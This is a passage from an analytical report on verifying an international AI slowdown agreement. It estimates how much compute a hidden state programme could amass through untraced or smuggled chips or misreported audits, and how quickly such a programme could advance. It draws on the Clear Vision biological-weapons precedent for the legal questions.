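The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997, under the senior scientist Gene Johnson. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a small Soviet-designed germ bomb, and wanted to know how much harm the bomb could do. After its spies failed to find or buy one, it had a replica made and ran two sets of tests at Battelle, a military contractor. Intelligence officials told Miller and colleagues that the replica lacked a fuse and other essential parts, and that the tests used only harmless substitutes. The size of the team, the cost and the test results are not public. The CIA ended the project in 2000, after the tests had started an argument inside the government over whether the project was legal.

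The dispute was over Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. One clause bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". Another bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". The CIA's lawyers considered the replica legal because it was meant for defence. A State Department official held that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it. "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," another official said. The text supports both readings, because the CIA built the replica for defence but copied a weapon that Soviet engineers had designed for hostile purposes.

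The White House learned of Clear Vision only after work had begun. A review led by one of its lawyers cleared the project, but officials debated the matter again after the tests and could not agree. The treaty does not mention research, so it was little help. Leitenberg traces this omission to the drafting, when American and Soviet diplomats dropped a British proposal to ban research aimed at producing the forbidden weapons. He had tried in 1970 to separate offensive from defensive research and found that the answer depended largely on what people already knew or suspected about a country's whole programme. He admits that this is circular, because whether people see defence or preparation for war then depends on whether they already trust the country.

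The *New York Times* revealed both biological projects on 4 September 2001, a few weeks after the US had rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the treaty. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such work secret had been a significant reason for the rejection. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, denied any connection that afternoon, according to the transcript in International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001). She also said all the work had gone through legal review and consultation between agencies. But former Clinton officials said the Pentagon had never told the White House about its germ factory. According to Leitenberg, the US should have included the projects in its yearly declarations under the treaty but did not.

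American arms control veterans disagreed about how serious this was. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, formerly the top lawyer at the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation" (Brugger 2001, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*). James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought the research "foolish, but not illegal" and wanted such work done in the open.

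Other governments said little. A European official told Brugger that Washington would have been the first to accuse another country of doing the same, and that other countries would now find it easier to present weapons work as defence. According to Leitenberg, Germany and Australia defended the American programme, while Iran and China criticised it only mildly. But the attacks of 11 September came a week after the disclosure, so the quiet response is poor evidence that states would tolerate a similar surprise at another time.

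An AI proxy would be harder to justify than either biological project. The Pentagon could say it had used harmless substitutes, and the CIA could say it had left out the fuse, but a capable model has no harmless substitute because its capability is what the operators need to measure. The Nth Country team had a milder version of this problem. American law treats any nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, so the three physicists needed security clearances to do their own work, and the Energy Department still withholds most of what they wrote.

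A slowdown agreement could at least avoid the argument over intent by permitting the proxy project in advance. If the agreement named the site, the number of chips and the foreign inspectors, a party could show that it was keeping to the exemption without proving its motives. A rival might still suspect that the project was a cover for getting ahead.

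## How much compute a hidden programme could have

The operators of a proxy project have to decide how many chips to give it, so they need to know how many a hidden programme could have. Such a programme can get compute either by keeping chips that inspectors have never found or by using chips in a declared data centre for unreported work. Inspectors would look for missing chips with production records, satellites and informants, and for unreported work with audits and measuring devices.

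### Counting the missing chips

Inspectors would start with the number of AI chips ever made, then subtract those they had inspected and those that had broken or been scrapped. The remainder is the unaccounted stock. If the records are right, a hidden programme cannot have more chips than this, but most of the unaccounted chips may belong to ordinary companies that inspectors have not yet visited.

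Production records are probably the most reliable part of the calculation, because so few companies make advanced chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could compare the chip makers' figures with memory sales, making a false count harder to sustain. The paper puts the total so far at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Analysts using public information have traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. They attribute about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. With more work, analysts could probably trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million untraced.

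Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The same analysts have located only 15 per cent of the chips, about 3 million, in specific buildings. They looked only for large sites, and inspectors with a right of entry would locate many more. But if an agreement began tomorrow and counted only the chips in those buildings, about 17 million would be unaccounted for.

The subtraction has already turned up one large gap. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's check of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 count as roughly 111,000 H100e, because most of them seem to be newer and faster than the H100. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none reached China.

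The unaccounted stock is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can change the estimate greatly. Suppose chip makers have produced 200 million H100e, inspectors have verified 197 million, and owners can prove that 1 million are broken. That leaves 2 million unaccounted for. If the production figure and the inspectors' count could each be wrong by half a per cent, or about 1 million, the true number could be anywhere from zero to 4 million.

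Records are also weaker for chips made inside a state that might cheat. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If a quarter of Huawei's output went unreported, the missing compute could equal nearly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, and foreign companies' records might not show it.

Chip losses are also hard to check. A government that wanted to hold chips back would gain from overstating how many had failed, so inspectors would want to see the failed chips before subtracting them from the total. Hidden chips would fail too, and a hidden programme would struggle to replace them, so its original stock would shrink over a slowdown of ten years or more.

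### Looking for hidden sites

When the records are incomplete, inspectors have to search for buildings. Satellites can do this today without the host country's consent. A large data centre's most distinctive feature is its cooling equipment, which is more ordinary at smaller sites. The figures below come from *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Chips on site | Steady power use | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide above this size |
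|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The paper's claim that satellites are good at finding data centres above 10 MW depends on a single study by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise data centres in images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is weak evidence on which to base a treaty, though intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in public research.

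Electricity companies already meter their customers, so if they cooperated, inspectors could search for large loads that stay the same day and night. Most offices use far less power at night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines don't. The US alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Power bills could therefore help inspectors choose which buildings to visit, but couldn't show whether there are AI chips inside.

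These methods work much less well against someone trying to defeat them. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could locate sites of more than 100,000 H100e within days or weeks, but they call secret work on undeclared chips a significant challenge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that a state which already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000, and could link many such clusters for a single training run. It adds that each year's chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt as the previous year's. At that rate, the same computing needs only a tenth of the electricity after five years. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centres.

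Splitting a hidden programme into many sites gives inspectors more chances to find it. A programme with a million H100e in clusters of 5,000 would have 200 sites. If each site had an independent 2 per cent chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site were 0.1 per cent, that would fall to 18 per cent. Both per-site probabilities are invented, but they show that even a weak detection method can be useful against a large programme, especially if finding one site leads inspectors to the next.

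Visits are the most accurate way to count chips in a known building. Nvidia and American export officials already make limited checks on some buyers, but the US and China have no right to inspect each other's data centres. Visits can also produce a wrong count if inspectors are deceived. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of Super Micro, a server maker, and two others with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an FBI official's allegation that the defendants had deceived the auditors sent to count the equipment. Super Micro faces no charges and says it is cooperating.

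Whistleblowers and spies might discover a site of any size and could explain what it is for. Both exist today, but outsiders can't know how often they would succeed. A small site employs fewer people who might talk, so three years without anyone coming forward offers some reassurance about a programme that needs thousands of staff but very little about one that needs fifty.

### What chip smuggling suggests

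The best evidence on how many chips can escape official control comes from smuggling. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock at the time and about a third of China's.

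Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. For the first, it added up alleged cases of diversion, which come to almost 300,000 H100e, about nine tenths of it from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it started from sellers in China, some of whom journalists have interviewed. It multiplied the likely number of sellers by the chips each might sell in a year and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave 700,000.

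The weakest number is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's median guess is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all 300,000 alleged H100e had reached China, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply 375,000 in total, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 3 million. The second method narrows this range, but it depends on guesses about sellers that nobody has counted properly.

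Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, later estimated a total of 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. The three estimates overlap, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took parts of its second method from CNAS.

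Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chip smuggling but does not prove it.

New cases were still appearing at the end of 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies in the US had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reviewed five American prosecutions involving transit through Southeast Asia. It also reported that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need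 licences, with exceptions for some American companies.

Developers can also use chips in another country remotely. Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model released in July 2026, may be an example. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said its developer had trained it on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out remote use, which is often legal. Under a slowdown agreement, renting chips for a hidden programme under a false description would count as diversion inside a declared data centre.

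Inspectors might quickly find most of the chips smuggled into China if Beijing honestly helped to trace them, because ordinary Chinese companies bought many of them and China does not forbid their sale. But if Beijing meant to cheat, it could start with a large stock of chips that American records show as sold to somebody else.

### The estimates behind Plan A

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects gives the most direct published estimate of how much compute a hidden programme could get. The estimate is for a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal, while the US competently carries out Plan A's controls. By the start of the deal, the effort could have between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is roughly 0.5 per cent, the figure mentioned earlier. The range is an 80 per cent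 interval, so the project sees a one-in-ten chance of a share above 1.4 per cent.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. On that total, the interval runs from 0.2 million to 2.8 million H100e, with a median of 1 million. But people discussing the scenario have also cited a median of 1.5 million, and the group says it assumed only 500,000 in the branch that follows a hidden Chinese programme.

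All three numbers fall inside the interval, since 1.5 million is 0.75 per cent of the total and 500,000 is 0.25 per cent. A member of the group explained that the 1.5 million figure does not yet allow for detection, which may account for part of the difference. The 500,000 figure is an assumption for one story, and a proxy built to match it would be too small in well over half of the cases the project considers possible.

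In *Introducing Plan A*, 1.5 per cent of chips are untraced, which would be 3 million H100e on the same total. This is close to the upper end of the interval, so it seems to be a cautious figure for what might be missing rather than a best guess.

Past smuggling gives some reason to doubt the interval. Epoch AI's 3 per cent is twice the upper end of the AI Futures Project's range, and smugglers who kept up that share until 2029 would have 6 million H100e. The AI Futures Project could reasonably reply that it assumes much stricter controls and that Chinese companies hold the smuggled chips in many separate lots. But those points depend on the US tightening its enforcement well before the deal and on China being unable to gather the lots unnoticed.

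### Choosing the size of the proxy

A proxy sized at the median of 1 million H100e would have a one in two chance of being too small. At 2.8 million, the upper end of the interval, the chance would still be one in ten. Even the smaller proxy would be large by recent standards, since Epoch AI compares its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e to all the compute that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025.

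To estimate probabilities beyond the interval, we have to assume a shape for the distribution above the median. In the table, we assume that the logarithm of the hidden programme's size follows a normal curve there, with the median fixed at 1 million and the upper end of the interval at 2.8 million. The table also gives the chance that at least one of several hidden programmes has more chips than the proxy, if their sizes are independent.

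| Proxy's chips (H100e) | One hidden programme | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 1.7 million | 25% | 44% | 58% |
| 2.8 million | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| 3.7 million | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 6.5 million | 1% | 2% | 3% |

There could realistically be two hidden programmes, because both the US and China could cheat. The AI Futures Project thinks an American effort could probably divert a similar share, though it has studied this less closely. It is reasonable to assume the two programmes are independent if they belong to rival states that hold back chips from their own supplies, but not if they belong to groups that buy from the same smugglers, since those groups compete for the same chips. In that case the table overstates the risk. If several hidden sites share their results, the operators should treat them as a single programme and add up their chips.

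These percentages cover only the number of chips. As explained earlier, a hidden team with equal resources can outperform the proxy through luck. A proxy needs about 3.4 to 6.6 times the hidden programme's compute to reduce that risk to 5 per cent, assuming an invented figure for how much teams differ. Multiplying 2.8 million by those factors gives 9.5 to 18 million H100e. That is more than necessary, because a hidden programme is unlikely to be both unusually large and unusually lucky. If size and luck are independent and both follow normal curves on a logarithmic scale, a proxy of about 6 to 10 million H100e would keep the combined risk at 5 per cent. This is still 3 to 5 per cent of the world's AI compute. If the parties cannot spare that much, they will have to run a smaller proxy and add a margin to its results.

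A search that finds nothing would justify a somewhat smaller proxy, because large programmes are easier to find. Suppose the operators initially give a hidden programme a 25 per cent chance of having 0.2 million H100e, a 50 per cent chance of 1 million and a 25 per cent chance of 2.8 million. Suppose also that inspectors would have a 10, 40 and 80 per cent chance, respectively, of finding a programme of each size. If they find nothing, the chance that the programme has 2.8 million falls from 25 to 9 per cent, and the chance that it has 0.2 million rises from 25 to 39 per cent. The detection rates are again invented, and the operators would need real ones before they took chips away from the proxy.

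### Computing time inside declared data centres

A hidden programme doesn't need missing chips if it can use declared ones without reporting the work. Scher lists checks on declared chips separately from ways to find covert projects, because inspectors already know where the declared chips are and have to find out what they are being used for.

An estimate of hidden compute could begin with the AI company's own records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of every job run on its chips. Each entry would record the GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran) and details such as who started the job and what code and data it used. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then separate "capabilities" work, which helps make AI more capable, from everything else. The company would also estimate how much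 compute stood idle and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check.

Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote the Plan A scenario, consider this basic version too weak for a slowdown. A company could do research on outside compute that is never recorded in the database, or describe capabilities work as something else. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if people tried hard to mislead them. That figure is a judgement about a proposed system, and nobody has measured such an error in practice.

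The size of the loophole depends on what the 6 per cent is a share of. The most natural reading is all the compute a company uses, since the database covers all of it and the published disclosure divides up the total. If audits with that error covered 200 million H100e, companies could misreport the equivalent of 12 million. That is twelve times the median for missing chips and more than four times the upper end of the interval. The audit error would exceed the median of 1 million once audits covered about 17 million H100e, or 8 per cent of the world total.

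On a narrower reading, the 6 per cent applies only to compute that companies report as capabilities work. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, such work takes up 20 per cent of a company's compute, compared with 66 per cent without a slowdown. A 6 per cent error in that share would be 1.2 per cent of the total, or 2.4 million H100e worldwide. Even on this reading, diverted time would exceed the median estimate for missing chips, though not the upper end.

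A hidden programme could not use all of this. Some of the error would come from honest mistakes or disputes about borderline projects, and if 100 companies each misreported a little, that compute would not be pooled in one secret laboratory. The greater danger is that one large company, or a state that controls several, would use all of its misreported compute for a single purpose. A company with 20 million H100e could divert 1.2 million H100e this way, about as much as the median hidden programme with its own chips would have.

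An important advantage of declared chips for inspectors is that the parties can switch them off if an audit leaves too much doubt. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore treats a complete shutdown as the last resort. The parties could use shutdowns more freely under the MIRI draft than under Plan A, which depends on companies continuing to run enormous numbers of chips.

### Measuring what the chips do

Inspectors would trust a company's records more if they could check them against their own measurements. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) distinguishes between controlling where hardware goes and changing the design of chips to make them easier to monitor or control. Redesigning chips would not help with the millions already in use, so researchers are also studying devices that inspectors could attach from outside. Some would record electricity use, and others would record the traffic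 between chips, which is heavy when many of them train a model together.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies a power meter that inspectors own and whose readings the operator cannot forge. Software searches the readings for the pattern that training leaves in a data centre's power use. Trying to disguise the pattern slows training somewhat, so the meter could limit a hidden programme even if it failed to expose it. The paper does not model an operator who removes the pattern altogether, which it lists as a limitation.

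A power meter could also limit how much unreported computing is possible, since all computing uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings give only a loose limit when inspectors know little about the declared work. For example, if a declared job could plausibly have used between 80 and 100 units of energy, a reading of 100 means that up to 20 units could have gone to undeclared work. Inspectors can narrow that range by rerunning the declared job on their own hardware and measuring how much energy it uses.

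*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the electric current a chip draws with earlier recordings of the declared work. The check depends on the quality of those recordings. In one test, they covered only the stage in which a model generates its answer. The detector caught every case of other work running alongside, but it also raised false alarms for 99.97 per cent of the time the chips were idle. Inspectors would notice that failure, but poor or corrupted recordings can also make the detector miss hidden training without raising any false alarms, leaving inspectors with no sign that anything was wrong. This is a real risk because the recordings come from the operator's own chips.

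All three papers date from October and November 2026, and their methods are at the research stage. In summer 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues were still asking the US government, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, to speed up the development of verification technology. The operators of an early proxy might therefore have to rely mostly on audits and inspectors' visits, and assume a larger error than they would with later instruments.

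### Why a fixed percentage hides more chips each year

A hidden programme's compute depends on how many chips it has, but estimates of diversion are usually given as percentages. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that 0.5 per cent would be diverted, which would have been about 100,000 H100e. The project expects the world to have 200 million at the start of 2029, and 0.5 per cent of that is 1 million. To keep the hidden stock below 100,000, inspectors would have had to account for 99.5 per cent of the chips in 2025, and would have to account for 99.95 per cent in 2029.

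One reason to sign a deal early is that, once it is in force, inspectors can follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, so growth in the world's stock need not add to the number of missing chips. The hidden stock would then depend mainly on how many chips existed when the deal began and how long the cheat had to prepare.

Diverted computing time, by contrast, depends on how much compute is running at the moment. If auditors can miss 1 per cent of the work in declared data centres, they can miss 2 million H100e when those data centres hold 200 million and 20 million when they hold 2 billion. Plan A deliberately lets declared compute grow, because governments can guard chips more easily than ideas. Its auditors would have to improve as fast as the data centres expanded to keep the possible diversion constant. Otherwise, the proxy project would need more chips every year, even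 if no more chips went missing.

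## What a small programme can achieve with limited compute

The hidden Chinese programme in *AI 2040* has 500,000 H100e. The declared projects use 200 times as much for AI research, about 100 million H100e, which is roughly half of the world's total in early 2029. But the hidden programme is very large by the standards of 2025. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) puts the training compute of that year's frontier models at roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 500,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in six days.

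A hidden programme of this size could therefore easily rebuild the AI of 2025 if it knew the methods. Whether it could also overtake the declared projects depends on how much of AI progress requires chips rather than ideas alone.

### Training, experiments and AI researchers

AI developers use research compute to train the models they intend to use, to run experiments to find better methods, and increasingly to run existing models as researchers that write code and plan the next experiments.

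A compute shortage affects training most directly. With the same methods, a run that takes the declared projects three months would take a programme with a 200th of their chips 50 years, so it would have to train a weaker model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* allows a rough estimate of how much weaker. If methods stay the same, a model's time horizon is proportional to its training compute raised to the power of about 0.454. A model trained with a 200th of the compute would then have a time horizon about 11 times shorter, for example one hour instead of eleven.

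A hidden programme could reduce this handicap by putting all its chips into one training run, though without experiments it would stop finding better methods. The study assumes that developers use about a tenth of their research compute for training, so this would shrink the gap in training compute from 200-fold to 20-fold.

Experimenters can adapt more easily because they can test ideas on small models and abandon the bad ones early, though they still test fewer ideas at a time. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, counts this limit on parallel experiments as one of two main obstacles to very fast AI progress without new chips. The other is that training each new generation of AI could take months. Forethought thinks developers might get round both, partly because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments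 and training runs need.

The number of AI systems a programme can use as researchers falls in proportion to the chips it has to run them. If the declared projects ran 10 million copies of a research model, the hidden programme could run 50,000 copies of the same model on the same share of its chips. Human researchers need chips only for their experiments, so a chip shortage slows the programme less while people still do most of the research.

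### How research speed depends on compute

Modellers often combine these effects in one simple law, using the research elasticity introduced earlier, ε:

speed ∝ (research compute)^ε

If the elasticity ε is 1, half the chips would mean half the speed, and if it is 0, the number of chips would make no difference. If the declared projects have k times as much research compute, the hidden programme is k^ε times slower. The table applies this formula to the 500,000 H100e in the scenario and to the AI Futures Project's median and upper estimates of what could be hidden, with 100 million H100e for the declared projects.

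| Hidden programme's chips | Compute gap | Times slower at ε = 0.3 | At ε = 0.5 | At ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 200-fold | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| 1 million H100e | 100-fold | 4 | 10 | 25 |
| 2.8 million H100e | 36-fold | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The choice of elasticity matters more than the number of chips. The AI Futures Project's implied elasticity of about 0.78 would make the smallest programme 62 times slower, and the project's 80 per cent interval would give a range of 18 to 120 times. These figures are valid only if a rule estimated for a tenfold gap in compute also applies to a 200-fold gap.

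These figures compare programmes whose AI systems are equally capable. Gan multiplies the effect of compute by a productivity term that grows as AI improves. In his example, research with the best models is ten times as fast as research with the weakest ones on the same chips. A hidden programme with weaker models would therefore fall further behind than the table suggests, and one that had stolen a strong model would do better.

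The table also compares the hidden programme with everybody else put together, although rival companies duplicate much of each other's work. A member of the AI Futures Project instead put the hidden programme's compute at about a thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the deal. This is a better basis for checking Plan A's estimate that a hidden programme would need more than a decade. One reader asked why it would take that long to do what leading companies in an open race would apparently do in about a year. With a 30-fold gap, one year of their work would take the hidden programme 5.5 years at an elasticity of 0.5, 11 years at 0.7 and 14 years at 0.78. The estimate is therefore consistent with the group's own elasticity, but at 0.5 something else would have to slow the hidden programme for it to take that long.

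### Evidence on the elasticity

Nobody has measured the research elasticity directly. Gan's 0.5 is an assumption, and the AI Futures Project's figure comes from a model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* cites an estimate by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that labour had a weight of about 0.67 in OpenAI's research, which leaves 0.33 for experimental compute. If research speed rises less than proportionally when labour and compute grow together, the elasticity would be below 0.33.

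With an exponent of 0.33 on compute, a 200-fold shortage of compute slows research by a factor of only about 6. But this assumes the hidden programme has as many researchers as the declared projects. If it has a tenth as many, its research would be 27 times slower by the same estimate.

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers need chips to run. If they did all the research, a programme with 200 times fewer chips would have 200 times fewer researchers and 200 times less compute for experiments. The elasticity with respect to total compute would then be close to 1, except that many researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. This may explain much of the difference between an estimate based on OpenAI's past, when people did most of the work, and the AI Futures Project's figure for an intelligence explosion. A proxy's operators would have to expect the elasticity to rise as AI systems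 took over more of the research.

The elasticity could also change with the size of the shortage. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard economic formula in which compute K and labour L can partly replace each other:

effective research effort = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight of compute, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is positive, a hidden programme can largely make up for missing chips by hiring people. When ρ is negative, extra people help little because they spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. When ρ is 0, the formula reduces to one with a fixed exponent for each input.

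Suppose that γ is a third, that both sides have equal staff and that research speed is proportional to effective effort. With 200 times less compute, the hidden programme is 2 times slower if ρ is 0.5, 6 times slower if ρ is 0, and 67 times slower if ρ is −1. When ρ is −1, a tenfold shortage slows research only 4 times, so the elasticity is 0.6, compared with 0.79 for the 200-fold shortage. An elasticity measured by comparing two large companies could therefore greatly understate how much a lack of compute would slow a hidden programme.

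Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other. Epoch AI expects some dependence because such dependence is common elsewhere in the economy.

Proxy projects could estimate the elasticity better by giving two teams with similar staff very different numbers of chips. If equally equipped teams typically differ in speed by a factor of 1.5, the invented figure used earlier, one pair with a fourfold difference in chips would measure the elasticity with a standard error of about 0.4, which is too large to distinguish 0.3 from 0.7. A 100-fold difference would reduce the error to about 0.12. The operators could run one team with a million H100e and another with 10,000, and the second team would be cheap.

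### How long algorithmic progress takes to close the gap

The elasticity describes a programme's own research, but a hidden programme may also get methods that other people discover. If all algorithmic progress reached it, and that progress reduced the compute needed for a given capability g-fold each year, the programme would make up a k-fold compute shortage in ln k / ln g years. The table gives the result for a 200-fold shortage.

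| Yearly saving in compute | Basis | Time to make up a 200-fold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Historical estimate for 2012 to 2023 | 4.8 years |
| 6-fold | Middle case, twice the historical rate | 3.0 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI's lower figure for 2023 to 2025 | 1.9 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's upper figure for 2023 to 2025 | 1.3 years |

By the end of this period, the hidden programme could train a model as good as the declared projects could have trained at the start. It would then have caught up under the MIRI draft, where the declared projects would have made no progress in the meantime, but not under Plan A, where they would have kept improving.

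Without outside help, the wait would be far longer. At an elasticity of 0.5, the hidden programme does research 14 times more slowly than the declared projects, so a saving that takes the declared projects 4.8 years would take the hidden programme 68. The same calculation gives 24 years at an elasticity of 0.3 and almost 200 at 0.7. How ideas reach the hidden programme may therefore matter even more than how many chips it has.

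### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The threefold rate comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues and covers pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also counts post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training compute for their ability, and estimates a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year.

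The higher figures are for catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to match a level of capability that somebody has already reached. They apply to a hidden programme only while it is behind the declared projects and can learn from finished models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 tests. Its statistical method puts every model's ability and every test's difficulty on one scale, so researchers can compare models from different years that never took the same tests. The rate of efficiency improvement it found was faster than in earlier work but broadly consistent with it. In an online discussion of MIRI's estimate, Rohin Shah, a co-author at Google DeepMind, agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

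MIRI's range may be too high. Developers may train recent models to do well on popular tests, and test questions may have leaked into the training data. Reasoning models also use a lot of compute each time they answer a question, which does not count as training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to such models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but greatly increased the compute needed for each use. A programme with few chips would need that extra compute every time it ran its AI researchers.

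Data on time horizons leave wide uncertainty about how fast the compute needed for a given task falls. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates 3.5-fold a year, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) still gives the range of published estimates as 3- to 60-fold. Work that needs 500,000 H100e today would fit within the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100e in about nine years at 3-fold a year, or two and a half years at 60-fold.

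A slowdown would probably reduce all these rates. People and companies would put less effort into research they could not use or that the agreement banned. Under Plan A, governments would encourage companies to improve their models mainly by using more compute. Algorithmic progress has also depended on a growing supply of chips for experiments, which an agreement could restrict.

### What happens when compute stops growing

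*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes this dependence explicit. Capability depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ shows how much extra experiments help, and β shows how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If experimental compute keeps growing at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of this ratio for OpenAI is about 0.95, so the two would grow at nearly the same rate.

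The study used OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when both its compute and its models' time horizons grew roughly exponentially. It combined this with OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which imply slower growth from about 2028. On the old trend, models would reach 50 per cent reliability on one-month tasks in 2029. With slower compute growth, they would reach it in 2033, and the delay in reaching 80 per cent reliability on the same tasks would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder tasks because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth has slowed.

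These delays depend on the link between training compute and capability, which the study tested on the Llama and Qwen model families. A single slope for both families explained about 91 per cent of the variation in time horizons within them, or 95 per cent after correcting for how developers split compute between model size and training data. But the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models. Allowing for this increases the forecast delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

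When the model includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The model leaves out AI systems that speed up research, so the delays it projects could be too long if such systems become important before 2030.

A hidden programme with a fixed stock of chips would keep improving for many years, even though the study's simple rule implies no progress without growth in compute. The rule describes a long-run balance that a growing company approaches within months, but a programme with fixed compute would approach it very slowly.

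If compute is fixed and efficiency starts at 1 and initially improves at rate g, the equation gives an efficiency of (1 + βgt)^(1/β) after t years. With a β of 0.5 and an initial rate equivalent to a threefold saving a year, the field would need 24 years to achieve a 200-fold saving, compared with 4.8 years if the exponential trend continued. Both figures assume that the hidden programme receives every improvement. The value of β is an assumption, but the calculation shows how much a slowdown could gain from freezing compute for experiments. The MIRI draft would come closer to such a freeze than Plan A, which lets declared data centres grow.

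### Whether small experiments are enough

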